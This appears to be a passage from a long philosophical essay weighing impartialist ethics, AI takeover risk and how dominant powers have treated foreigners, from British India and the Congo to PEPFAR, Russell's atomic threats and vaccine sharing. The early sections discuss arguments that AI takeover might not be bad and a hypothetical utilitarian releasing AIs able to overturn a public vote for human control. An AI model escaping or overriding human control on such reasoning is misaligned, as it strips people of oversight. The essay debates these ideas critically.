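Bostrom's case for survival counts people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we do, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, not because it prevents new ones. Impartialists can hold this view because it gives every living person the same weight. It can lead them to accept far greater extinction risks.

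In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building superintelligence would then lengthen the average life if the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is slightly more than 40. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. When he includes safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years, with a brief pause just before full deployment.

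One reader pointed out that the same sum would justify killing 97% of humanity today to give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper leaves the interests of future generations for later work, so it doesn't withdraw his earlier argument.

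It also gives much less support to a national race than the 97% figure seems to, because that figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it. If a rival would build it a few years later anyway, racing gains only those years. About 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of humanity. So even if superintelligence ended nearly all deaths at once, each year gained would justify adding only about 0.75 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

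### Whether AI minds count

The formula gives extinction a value of zero, but if humans lose control of AI and die out, the AIs may survive. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. He also describes a future in which unconscious machines replace us and nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. Whether AI takeover ends everything of value therefore depends partly on whether the AIs are conscious.

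Another forum post used this to attack what it called the standard case for delaying AI. That case holds that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, that delay reduces the risk of AI taking over, and that delay is therefore worth almost any loss to people alive now. The post objected that an asteroid would end civilisation, while AIs that replaced us might carry on a civilisation of their own. It argued that people who treated the two disasters alike were valuing the human species for its own sake. A utilitarian who gives all feeling beings equal weight can't value the species in that way.

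He accepted that a utilitarian could argue for delay on the grounds that AIs would feel nothing or have worse aims than humans, but said that few had done so. In the comments, others replied that he was shifting the burden of proof, because equal value is also a strong claim. They argued that AIs would probably care about different things from us, which would make the world worse by our values. He answered that AI civilisation might turn out much better or much worse than ours.

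If he is right, a longtermist should tolerate more risk from racing. Suppose someone thinks that AIs that took over would be equally likely to feel nothing or to create a world as good as the better power's. The expected value of AI takeover is then 0.5 instead of 0, and in the main example racing is worthwhile until the risk reaches 36% instead of 22%. At a value of 0.8, racing would be worthwhile at any risk. If AI takeover would instead produce great suffering, with a value of −0.5, the limit falls to 18%. A government could hardly ask the public to accept a greater chance of dying based on such guesses.

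AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) treats willingness to make that trade as a danger in itself. If AIs could get far more wellbeing than humans do from the same electricity, a total utilitarian would have reason to give them nearly all resources. Carl Shulman and Bostrom have described a compromise in which such beings receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. The essay quotes one researcher, Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. It concedes that the influential utilitarians it names may not endorse extinction.

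In its most relevant example, which involves lock-in, the public votes to keep humans in control of society. Forethought would count permanent decisions about AI rights among those that could damage the whole future, and a utilitarian might see this vote as the same kind of mistake and be tempted to release AIs able to overturn it. "Lock-in" can therefore describe either a dictator's permanent rule or a democratic majority's refusal to hand over power.

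Giving Americans and Chinese people equal weight doesn't settle this dispute, because it leaves open how much weight to give AIs. Counting AI welfare could change which state looks better. If AI minds came to outnumber people, how good the future would be under each state would depend mostly on how that state treated them. The essay on CCP dominance suggests this might favour the West, because of its greater concern for animals, but notes that American factory farming is awful too.

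AI Frontiers recommends Eigenism, a theory on which people should care more about those more closely connected to them. It would have people favour humans over AIs, their own children over strangers, and presumably compatriots over foreigners. Someone who adopted it to protect humanity from machines would also have a reason to put their own country first. An impartialist can oppose replacing humans on other grounds, such as the right of eight billion people not to be killed, and still give foreigners the same weight as fellow citizens.

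## Historical record: how dominant powers have treated foreigners

Comparing possible AI leaders over the long run requires an estimate of how good the world would be under each. Anyone who makes such an estimate is extrapolating from how powerful states have treated foreigners. British rule in India is a good place to start because two of its best-known defenders were utilitarians who claimed to judge it by its effects on Indians.

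### The Mills and British India

James Mill spent twelve years writing a *History of British India*. In 1819 the East India Company, the trading company that then governed much of the subcontinent, gave him an important post. According to Winch's *James Mill and India* (1966), Mill thought India cost Britain money, because the Company had made no surplus since 1797 and a small number of strangers ruling a vast population would always need a large army. He still called British government there "a blessing of unspeakable magnitude" to Indians. His claim that Britain should rule for the sake of the people it ruled was an early version of the benevolent-power argument.

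James Mill based *The History of British India* on poor evidence. He had never been to India and knew no Indian languages, and he presented this as an advantage, arguing that close observers formed partial impressions. He ranked societies on a scale of civilisation by how far they pursued utility, and put Hindus somewhat below feudal Europe. He also held that the worst abuse of European power was better than the mildest "Oriental despotism", a belief that no amount of British misrule could have disproved. The East India Company gave the book as a prize to its best trainees. Horace Wilson, who edited a later edition, thought it had taught young officials to rule harshly and without sympathy.

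His son John Stuart Mill, who also worked for the Company, was more careful. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that foreign rule over a people not yet ready to govern themselves was legitimate only if it did the most to help them improve. He called rulers who did not even aim at this "selfish usurpers". He believed Britain showed more conscience in dealing with foreigners than any other great nation.

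John Stuart Mill doubted that a free country's institutions would protect the foreigners it ruled. He called responsibility to the governed the greatest of all securities for good government, and thought responsibility to anyone else was as likely to do harm as good. He argued that British voters knew almost nothing about India. When they did intervene, it was often for English settlers, who had friends and newspapers at home and resented any protection of Indians as an injury to themselves. Even a public that wanted justice tended to hear from deposed princes and landlords, because the poor had no way to reach it. If he was right, American elections would do little to protect foreigners from an American AI hegemon.

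Mill's remedy was to let a permanent body of trained officials govern, with Parliament able to inspect and veto. He thought such a body would have only the interests of the governed to consider. He was defending his former employer, the Company, whose rule Parliament had abolished three years earlier against his advice. He also claimed that the Company's system had brought India constant, if not very rapid, improvement.

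### Famine, taxes and growth

The record does not support that claim well. The East India Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765. A famine that began in 1769 killed ten million people by the traditional estimate, which some historians think is much too high, yet the Company collected more land tax in 1771 than it had in 1768. Another famine killed more than five million Indians in 1876–78, while merchants kept exporting grain to Britain. In 1943, a famine in Bengal killed two to three million people. The economist Amartya Sen observed that independent India, with elections and a free press, had no famine on that scale. This fits John Stuart Mill's principle better than it fits his defence of the Company.

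Economic historians disagree about how much of this to blame on British policy. Tirthankar Roy gives more weight to failed monsoons and poor transport, and stresses that famines became rarer after 1900. Mike Davis, a critic of the empire, blames officials who put free trade and low spending ahead of relief. There is good evidence that British railways helped. Dave Donaldson estimated that a railway raised a district's real farm income by about 16%, and he and Robin Burgess found that failed rains killed fewer people in districts with a railway. But this doesn't excuse the meagre relief in the famines that still occurred.

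Taxation was heavy at first. Winch quotes the historian Eric Stokes, who wrote that land taxes provided more than half of the state's revenue and took nearly everything the soil produced beyond the cultivators' subsistence. In Bengal in 1793, Lord Cornwallis, the governor-general, had permanently fixed the land tax and given property rights to the zemindars, who had collected the tax from peasants. James Mill thought this sacrificed the cultivators to landlords who would never invest, and wanted the state to deal with peasants directly. He was probably right about this. Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer found that, after independence, farms in districts where the British had given the land to landlords had lower yields and less investment than farms where cultivators had held the rights.

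How much Indian wealth went to Britain is also disputed. Angus Maddison put the annual drain at roughly 1% of India's national income from the 1860s to the 1930s. Utsa Patnaik's much larger total of about $45 trillion depends mostly on the 5% interest it includes, at which a pound taken in 1770 would have grown to more than £100,000 today.

By Maddison's estimates, income per person rose by only 16% in India between 1820 and 1950, while it roughly quadrupled in Britain. That is a dismal result for British rule, which its defenders justified by the improvement it would bring. Without the British, India might have done much better, or it might have done worse. Over the same period, income per person nearly tripled in Japan, which stayed independent, but fell by about a quarter in China, which no foreign power fully colonised.

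### Islands, rubber and sugar

Economists have tried to avoid this problem by looking for places where chance decided how a colonial power treated people. Feyrer and Sacerdote (2007), in *Colonialism and Modern Income*, compared 81 islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian oceans. An extra century as a colony went with 52% higher income per person in 2000 (a coefficient of 0.42 on a logarithmic scale). Longer rule also went with lower infant mortality.

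To check whether colonisers had simply taken the best islands first, Feyrer and Sacerdote used wind patterns. Sailing ships reached islands on steady winds sooner and more often, but wind should have little direct effect on incomes now that ships have engines. Using only the part of colonial history that wind patterns predict, they found an even larger effect, 67% per century. However, wind is a fairly weak predictor, with an F-statistic (a measure of predictive strength) of 6, and economists usually want at least 10.

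The effect also depended on the coloniser. A century of British, French or Dutch rule added 0.5 to 0.6 on the same scale, a century of Spanish rule added only 0.2, and Portuguese rule had a negative effect. Years of rule after 1700 had a large benefit, while earlier years had no clear benefit. These findings support one premise of the benevolent-power argument, that dominant powers differ in how they treat people, but they also suggest that treatment depends as much on the century as on the country. Islands under the United States did best, which Feyrer and Sacerdote attribute to federal spending and the islanders' right to move to the mainland. Because the United States had admitted these islanders as members, their success is not evidence of how it treats foreigners.

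The study measures the incomes of people living on the islands now, many of whose ancestors came from elsewhere. In Puerto Rico, Spanish colonists forced the native Taíno to pan for gold. The Taíno population fell from an estimated 60,000 when the colonists arrived in 1505 to 1,500 by 1530. Jamaica once had tens of thousands of Arawaks, but none were left by the time Britain took the island in 1655. On Guam, the number of Chamorros fell from 12,000 to about 1,600 in less than 75 years, largely through disease. Feyrer and Sacerdote accept that Pacific islanders' total wellbeing since Europeans arrived may be lower than it would have been if Europeans had never come, although incomes today are higher. An impartialist who counts the dead can't treat higher incomes among the people who live there now as proof of good government.

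Extraction in the Congo did lasting damage to the descendants of the people who suffered it. King Leopold II of Belgium gained the territory in 1885, partly by convincing other European powers that he had philanthropic aims, such as ending the slave trade. He then gave private companies monopolies over its rubber. Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021) describes how two of these companies, Abir and Anversoise, ran their areas from 1892 to 1906. Each man had to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, which took ten of the fourteen days in one district. Armed sentries took families hostage and whipped or killed men who fell short. Soldiers had to bring back a human hand to account for each bullet. Historians estimate that about ten million people across the whole Congo, half its population, died between 1880 and 1920.

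The concession borders followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so nearby villages on either side were alike beforehand. Lowes and Montero used surveys from 2007 and 2014 to compare people living within 100 kilometres of the borders. Those inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, against an average of five, and were about a quarter less wealthy, and women and children were shorter for their age. The companies had replaced chiefs who resisted with men who would enforce the quotas, and chiefs inside the old borders are still 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected. They also maintain fewer roads and schools. People there trust one another more, perhaps because they have had to rely on neighbours instead of chiefs.

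Belgium's parliamentary government took over the Congo from Leopold in 1908 and announced a break with his methods. *After Red Rubber* describes cases from one forest district between 1908 and 1914, including company violence, ruthless military repression and sexual abuse by a civil servant. The change of ruler did not quickly change the conduct of people who still had unchecked power there.

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch government forced villagers in Java to grow sugar cane for its factories. *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy* (Dell and Olken, 2017) also used boundaries, comparing neighbouring villages inside and outside the area that supplied each factory. Villages that had to grow cane had more schools and much higher levels of education than their neighbours, both in colonial times and today.

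These results differ partly because the goods differed. Wild rubber needed only labour and a river to carry it away, and the companies expected competition from plantations elsewhere, so they took what they could quickly. Sugar needed mills, roads and a steady supply. The Dutch also wanted profit, but producing sugar left useful mills and roads behind. Lowes and Montero add that the Congolese state was weak and the violence came from outsiders with no ties to the villages.

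The studies also make different comparisons. The Congo and Java studies compare people under one form of colonial rule with neighbours who also lived in a colony, so neither estimates what independence would have brought. The island study compares longer rule with shorter. None of them counts the welfare of people who died under the system, and the villagers forced to cut cane did not benefit from their great-grandchildren's schooling.

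### The United States since 1945

The United States came out of the Second World War richer and stronger than any other country. Between 1948 and 1952 it gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, or about 5% of one year's American output. The money went to recent enemies as well as allies, while the Soviet Union was stripping factories from its part of Germany. The economic historians Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen concluded that the sums were too small to explain Europe's boom, and that the conditions attached, such as freer markets and stable budgets, mattered more.

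Washington also feared that communists would take power in France and Italy. Rivalry with communism motivated the aid and helps explain why it went to Western Europe and not to India, where incomes were much lower and the same money would have done more good.

It also led to a long series of interventions. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six open American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. About two in five of the covert attempts succeeded. In 44 of the 64, the United States backed authoritarian forces, and at least six aimed to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian government. Where the government fell, the country was afterwards less democratic and more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing. Some of these countries would probably have been unstable anyway, since the United States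 tended to act where there was already a crisis. But trying to replace a democracy with an authoritarian government is hard to reconcile with equal concern for the people involved, whatever the result.

The ratio of covert to open attempts also weakens the argument that free institutions restrain American power, because voters can't punish leaders for operations they don't know about. Journalists and congressional inquiries did expose many of these operations, but usually years later, after people living under the new governments had already suffered the consequences.

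The best evidence of American benevolence is PEPFAR, the programme against HIV that President George W. Bush announced in January 2003. The US government credits it with saving about 26 million lives, at a total cost of $110 to $120 billion, or between $4,000 and $5,000 a life. The government's figure comes from a model of what would have happened without the programme, but independent evidence also points to a large effect. Eran Bendavid and colleagues compared nine African countries that received the most PEPFAR money with others nearby, and estimated that the programme had prevented about 740,000 adult deaths by 2008. No rival forced the United States to do this, and few of the people it saved had anything to offer in return.

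George W. Bush invaded Iraq two months after announcing PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV/AIDS abroad. PEPFAR has probably saved many more people than the war killed. A utilitarian weighs the lives saved against the deaths and judges America's influence in those years to have been very good for foreigners. An impartialist who believes in rights denies that saving people in Zambia can make up for killing people in Baghdad. Both have to accept that a government can be generous and reckless towards foreigners at the same time, so benevolence may not be a fixed trait that we can infer from a country's history.

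In 2025 the United States cancelled most of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID. A study published in *The Lancet* that summer, by Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues, used data from 133 countries and assumed that the deep cuts would last. It projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (over two million a year), including about 4.5 million among children under five. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, later used the actual fall in spending to estimate that 500,000 to a million lives had been lost in the first year. Their figure is a better guide to what has happened so far, because Congress and other donors preserved some of the programmes. Both figures are modelled estimates, not counts of deaths. By either estimate, a few months of domestic politics did more harm to foreigners, who had no vote, than most wars do.

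### China by the same tests

Wright's comparison of the two countries counted illegal attacks on other states. Also considering lives, incomes and the treatment of people without a vote gives a fuller picture of China too.

China has lent more than it has donated, and it has funded nothing comparable to PEPFAR. AidData, an American research centre, counted $1.34 trillion of Chinese loans and grants to developing countries between 2000 and 2021, most of it on terms close to those of a commercial bank. Axel Dreher and colleagues estimated that each additional development project raised the recipient's economic growth by 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points two years later. A loan that builds roads and power stations may do a poor country more good than a smaller gift, but several borrowers have struggled to repay.

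China's worst conduct abroad was its support for the Khmer Rouge, who killed between 1.5 and two million Cambodians from 1975 to 1979. China was their main foreign backer, and it invaded Vietnam in 1979 partly to punish it for overthrowing them. The United States then voted to let the Khmer Rouge's representatives keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. Under Mao, China also armed insurgents in Burma, Malaya and Thailand. A Chinese equivalent of O'Rourke's count would be difficult to compile because the relevant archives are largely closed. America's record on interference therefore looks worse partly because researchers can find out more about it.

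China's treatment of its minorities may be the best guide to how it would treat foreigners it ruled directly. From 2017 the government held perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps in Xinjiang, in the country's north-west. The region's birth rate fell by nearly half between 2017 and 2019, according to official statistics. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing described the camps as vocational training centres that taught skills and prevented terrorism, and pointed to rising incomes. This resembles John Stuart Mill's defence of British rule in India, which held that a more advanced people could govern a less advanced one for its own improvement. Uyghurs have no more chance to dispute such a claim than Indians did under the rule Mill defended.

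The United States also drove Native Americans off their land and let southern states keep most Black citizens from voting until 1965. Black Americans' treatment improved a great deal as they gained political power, which Mill's principle predicts. People in Xinjiang have no comparable way to gain power, but foreigners under an American AI hegemon would not have the vote either. They should therefore expect something between the United States' treatment of people at home and its treatment of people in Guatemala or Iraq.

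### How much a handful of cases can show

There have been so few dominant powers that even a spotless record of treating foreigners well would be limited evidence about the next one. If six earlier powers had all treated foreigners well, and each was an independent test, the real chance that the next one would do so could still be as low as 61%. At that rate, six good outcomes in a row would happen about 5% of the time, the usual limit for dismissing a result as luck. In the earlier veil-of-ignorance example, Harsanyi's chooser wanted a chance of at least 74%. The actual record is far from spotless, and the cases aren't independent, since European empires copied and fought one another.

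The 81 islands provide many observations of what colonial rule did to incomes, but only seven or eight colonisers ruled them, so a conclusion about which kind of state governs foreigners best is still based on very few states.

People also choose cases that suit them. Someone who wants to discredit the idea of a benevolent hegemon will start with Leopold, and someone who wants to defend it will start with the Marshall Plan. It would be fairer to choose a rule first, such as including every state that has had power over more foreigners than citizens, and then score all of those states on deaths, incomes and self-government. That rule would include Leopold's Belgium and British India, but the best examples of generosity, such as PEPFAR and the Marshall Plan, fall outside it because they are aid to countries that governed themselves.

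### What changes if a power needs nobody

No past power had a decisive strategic advantage over the whole world. The nearest case, America's atomic monopoly, lasted four years. Earlier dominant states needed foreigners in ways that a state with decisive AI power might not. After the rebellion of 1857, Britain's army in India had about two Indian soldiers for every British one, and Britain could not have collected taxes there without Indian clerks. When enough Indians refused to cooperate, British rule became too expensive to continue.

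Being needed has not always protected people, though.

| What the power needed | When the need helped foreigners | When it hurt them |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Schools in Java's sugar villages | Rubber quotas in the Congo |
| Local soldiers and officials | Britain gave up ruling India when cooperation failed | Companies replaced Congolese chiefs with enforcers |
| Allies | Marshall Plan aid | American support for friendly dictators |
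| An edge over a rival | Competition to win over poor countries with aid | Most of the covert attempts at regime change |

A state whose machines did all its work and fighting would have less reason to do anything in either column. It would need neither forced labor to gather rubber nor schools to train villagers to run a mill. How foreigners fared would depend more on how much the state's leaders cared about them.

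Foreigners would still be living on land the state might want for mines, power stations or data centres. The closest parallel is the settlement of North America and Australia, where colonists wanted the land more than the labour of the people on it. Disease caused most of the deaths there, but settlers and governments had little to lose by expelling or killing the survivors. Historically, people who couldn't resist a ruler and whose work the ruler didn't need have been in a worse position than people the ruler wanted to exploit.

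Xinjiang gives an early indication of how far technology can replace people's cooperation. Human Rights Watch has described a police system there that combined data from cameras, phones and checkpoints to flag people for investigation. The region still advertised about 100,000 security jobs in a single year. Carrying out the detentions took an enormous number of people, and some of them leaked documents. If AI could do those jobs too, the state would no longer need the people who might leak.

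The hopeful reply is that AI would make a dominant state so rich that kindness to foreigners would cost it almost nothing. The Marshall Plan took over 1% of American output a year, while PEPFAR took less than 0.03%. If the American economy grew fifty-fold and the country still gave away 0.24% of its output, as it did in 2023, it would give $3.6 trillion a year. Divided among the 800 million poorest people, that is $4,500 each, which is five times what they live on now and enough to end extreme poverty.

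But wealth has not reliably made countries generous. Americans are more than four times as rich as they were in 1950 but give away a much smaller share of their income. In 2025 the United States cancelled most of USAID's programmes, although its total foreign aid was only about a quarter of 1% of its income. Britain, with a fraction of today's wealth, spent an estimated 1.8% of its national income each year for sixty years on suppressing the Atlantic slave trade, according to the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape. It had little strategic motive and acted because evangelical voters cared strongly and held the balance of power in Parliament. In the same decades Britain fought China to keep the Chinese market open to opium. Greater wealth makes it easier to help foreigners, but somebody with influence over the dominant state still has to want to help them.

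## Two case reports: the American atomic monopoly and the Covid-19 vaccines

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. People argued openly about whether it should use that monopoly, share it or give it up. In 2021 a few rich countries held most of the best Covid-19 vaccines, and had to decide how many to keep while people elsewhere died without them. The first case is useful for studying what happens when one state could control a technology like AI, and the second for studying how states share the benefits.

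### The offer to give up the bomb

Early in 1946 a board of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer worked out a plan to prevent a nuclear arms race. It became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the diplomat Dean Acheson and the board's leader, David Lilienthal. The plan called for an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the atomic industry. OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Energy Department's information office, explains that the plan relied less on inspection than on the authority's ownership of the materials and plants needed to make bombs. Cheating would be easier to spot, because any government running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed the plant was for.

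President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch made it stricter. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he wanted set penalties for violations that no country could escape by using its UN veto. The consultants had deliberately avoided both subjects. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto and wanted atomic weapons abolished before any authority was set up.

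The order of the steps was as hard to settle as the veto. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, so if the arrangement collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States was still armed. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs first, and might then have no way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach at the end of 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect.

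Stalin might have refused any terms, since he had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for control, beginning with one from the physicist Niels Bohr in July 1944. Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet Union before anyone had a bomb, but Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea. Nobody knows whether it would have worked, but it would not have asked one side to give up an advantage it already held.

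### Bertrand Russell's argument for using the monopoly

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, and he wanted a world government to restrain rival nations. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the United States should use its monopoly to help create one. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. If rival states all have nuclear weapons, they will sooner or later fight a war that destroys civilisation.
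2. Only a world authority with overwhelming force can prevent that war.
3. The Soviet Union will not accept such an authority unless it is afraid of the alternative.
4. While only the United States has the bomb, its side can make that threat, and would win the war if the threat failed. A later war would be far worse.
5. So the United States and its allies should threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepts international control.

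No step in this argument gives extra weight to Americans or to Russell's own compatriots. He expected Western Europe to suffer most. In a letter to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in California, Russell (1948) predicted that if Soviet troops overran the region, they would send nearly all its educated people to labour camps, where most would die. He hoped that waiting a few years would let the West defend itself better. But he wrote of a war that did Europe this much harm: "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while."

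Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* describes an article from the same year in which Russell ranked the ways the conflict might end. His first choice was an agreement to divide the world into two zones, his second was an early war that America won, and his third was a war that Russia won. He ranked a draw, after which both sides would prepare to fight again, below a Russian victory, which a nationalist would be unlikely to do.

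Scholars disagree about whether Russell was advocating preventive war. Blitz says he wasn't, because he proposed a threat that the Soviet Union could end by accepting controls. Perkins (1994) calls the same policy conditional advocacy of preventive war. Perkins later replied to Blitz that he doesn't mind which label people use, as long as they understand that Russell wanted the West to fight unless the Soviet Union accepted controls.

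An impartialist cares less about the label than about how likely the threat was to work. R. M. Hare, whose two levels of moral thinking Singer borrowed, argued that it can be right to threaten something that would be wrong to do. That defence is strongest when the threat will probably succeed or the person making it is bluffing. But Russell told Marseille that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, and later said that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. So by his own forecast, the policy he recommended would probably lead to war.

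Russell later gave inconsistent accounts of what he had said. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war a Communist invention. In 1959 John Freeman of the BBC asked him whether he had advocated one, and he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," according to The Spectator (1996). He then described a policy of threats. In his autobiography he said he had given the advice so casually that he soon forgot it, although he had repeated it in print and in speeches for three years. The biographer Ronald Clark thought he was trying to hide an embarrassing episode. Blitz blames years of badly worded accusations that eventually confused Russell.

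Russell was clearer about why he had changed his mind. He had favoured threats out of concern for human welfare, and the same concern led him to oppose them once both sides had hydrogen bombs and war might end the human race. By the late 1950s he thought that even submitting to the Soviet Union would be better than nuclear war.

### Whether events proved Russell wrong

No nuclear war followed when the Soviet Union got the bomb, but that may have been luck, so it doesn't necessarily refute him. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year since 1949, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would have been 46%. At 2% a year, it would have been 21%. The long peace is good evidence against a risk of 4% a year or more, but we can't tell from it whether the risk was 1% or 0.01%.

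An example with invented numbers shows how much the case for Russell's threat depends on that risk. Suppose the threat had an 80% chance of starting a war that killed 50 million people, or 40 million expected deaths, and that a later nuclear war would kill a billion. The threat would then save lives on average if it cut the chance of the later war by more than four percentage points. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of such a war by 2026 was 54%, so the threat would save lives on average even if it removed only a tenth of the danger. At 0.05% a year, the chance was under 4%, and the threat would cause more deaths than it prevented, on average, even if it removed all of the danger.

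A utilitarian therefore can't dismiss Russell just because the Cold War ended peacefully. The better objections are to his premises. He thought the two sides were unlikely to coexist and Russia was very unlikely to return to capitalism, but both happened within about 40 years. He got these forecasts wrong despite being exceptionally clever and having no patriotic motive, and anyone who wants to start a war to prevent a worse one needs much better forecasts.

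Russell also overestimated what the monopoly could do. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and military experts had told him that the bombs couldn't stop the Soviet army from reaching the English Channel. So even sole possession of the most powerful weapon yet built did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. The same experts expected Russia to still have no bomb in a few years' time, but it tested one less than sixteen months after Russell passed on their opinion.

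Even a victory might not have lasted. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, so the authority might have had to threaten one country after another. It might also have been more American than international. In a private letter of September 1945, Russell wrote that only an American war on Russia, leading to a "world empire", could save the world, though he said he would not dream of advocating it. In public he called for a confederation, but people living under either would have had to rely on American restraint.

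Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he would have invited the Soviet Union to join, started without the Soviets if they refused, and kept trying to bring them in. The American diplomat George Kennan recommended patient containment and warned that public threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to back down without humiliation. The US government mostly followed Kennan's advice.

The 1950 American policy paper NSC-68 rejected a surprise attack, partly because it would be repugnant to many Americans and partly because victory would not settle the conflict of ideas. That is some evidence that a leading democracy can restrain itself, though it would be stronger if the United States had been able to win easily. Not everyone who wanted to use the monopoly shared Russell's motives. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, a lifelong champion of the British Empire, proposed attacking Soviet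 cities unless the Soviet Union left Berlin and East Germany, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

### Who got the vaccines first

The first person to receive a Covid-19 vaccine outside a trial got it in Britain on 8 December 2020. Rich countries had already reserved far more doses than they needed. *Against vaccine nationalism* (Hassoun 2021) reports that Canada had secured enough to vaccinate its whole population nine times over, and that the United States, the European Union, Britain, Australia and Japan had secured enough to do so two to eight times. Some of the excess was insurance, because nobody knew which vaccines would work.

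Poorer countries depended on COVAX, an international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines. It aimed to distribute two billion doses by the end of 2021 and to cover 20% of people in the poorer countries it served. The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted every country to reach 40% by then. COVAX delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022. Rich countries' orders were one cause of the shortfall. Manufacturers also failed to meet their contracts, and India, which made much of COVAX's supply, held back exports during its own deadly wave in 2021.

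Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modelled the epidemic in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. They estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in the first year, or 14.4 million if official death counts are accurate, which many are not. They also estimated how many more people would have lived if every country had reached the WHO's 40% vaccination target.

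| Countries by income | Fully vaccinated by 8 December 2021 | Deaths prevented per 10,000 doses | Further deaths prevented at 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8% | 46 | 20 |
| Upper middle | 50.1% | 34 | 51,000 |
| Lower middle | 29.8% | 30 | 348,000 |
| Low | 3.6% | 26 | 200,000 |

Meeting the higher target would have saved about 599,000 lives, and meeting COVAX's lower target about 157,000. These figures measure the lives lost by missing the targets, not those lost to hoarding, because the model adds doses to poor countries without taking any from rich ones. The model also ends on 8 December, three weeks before the targets were due.

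The third column complicates the case for equal shares. The average dose saved more lives in rich countries, which have more old people and had better vaccines. Many of them also relaxed their restrictions, so vaccinated people were more exposed to infection. An impartialist trying to save as many lives as possible would therefore have sent a large share of the earliest doses to rich countries. But these are averages, and a third dose for a healthy 25-year-old in Canada did much less good than a first dose for a 70-year-old in Malawi.

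### What sharing a fixed supply would have done

*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) models what would have happened if the same world supply of vaccines had been distributed differently among 152 countries. If countries had pooled all their vaccines from the start of 2021 and otherwise behaved as they did, 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of the year. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries and by 25% in lower-middle-income ones, but risen by 22% in high-income countries. Giving priority to older people everywhere would have reduced the trade-off, with deaths falling by 30% in low-income countries and rising by 16% in high-income ones.

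A government that cared only about its own citizens would therefore have had good reason to refuse, while a utilitarian would have accepted. Moore and colleagues nevertheless conclude that sharing according to need benefits everyone. Their results come closer to supporting this when they assume that rich countries would have kept their restrictions for longer. Global deaths would then have fallen by 37%, or about 3.6 million, but the model leaves out the harm from longer lockdowns.

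That larger figure also depends on the model's assumption that new variants appear once a certain share of humanity has caught Covid, so that keeping infections low enough prevents the Delta variant from ever arising. Scientists found Delta in samples taken in India in 2020, before any mass vaccination. Sharing vaccines could at best have slowed its spread, so 1.3 million is the safer estimate. Even that estimate assumes that 80% of younger people and 90% of people over 60 in every country would have accepted a vaccine and that clinics could have delivered it, but many poor countries would have fallen short.

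### Priority up to a threshold

Some philosophers defended a degree of vaccine nationalism. In *Love thy neighbour?*, Ferguson and Caplan (2020) argue that everyone equally deserves protection from Covid, but that people also have special duties to their own communities, which duties to humanity don't automatically override. Hassoun took them to mean that duties to citizens are stronger, which Ferguson and Caplan (2021) deny in a reply. But if neither kind of duty is generally stronger, a health minister still needs a way to decide when to stop buying doses for her own country and start sending them abroad.

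In *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism*, Emanuel and colleagues (2021) propose a rule they call fair priority for residents. A government may keep as many doses as it needs to bring deaths at home down to a level that society doesn't treat as a crisis, if it also takes reasonable public health measures. They set that level at a bad flu season, which kills roughly 50,000 people in the United States, or about 140 a day averaged over a year. If Covid were killing 500 Americans a day, the government could keep its doses for residents. Once deaths fell to flu levels, it would have to do its part to send doses abroad, even if many young Americans were still waiting.

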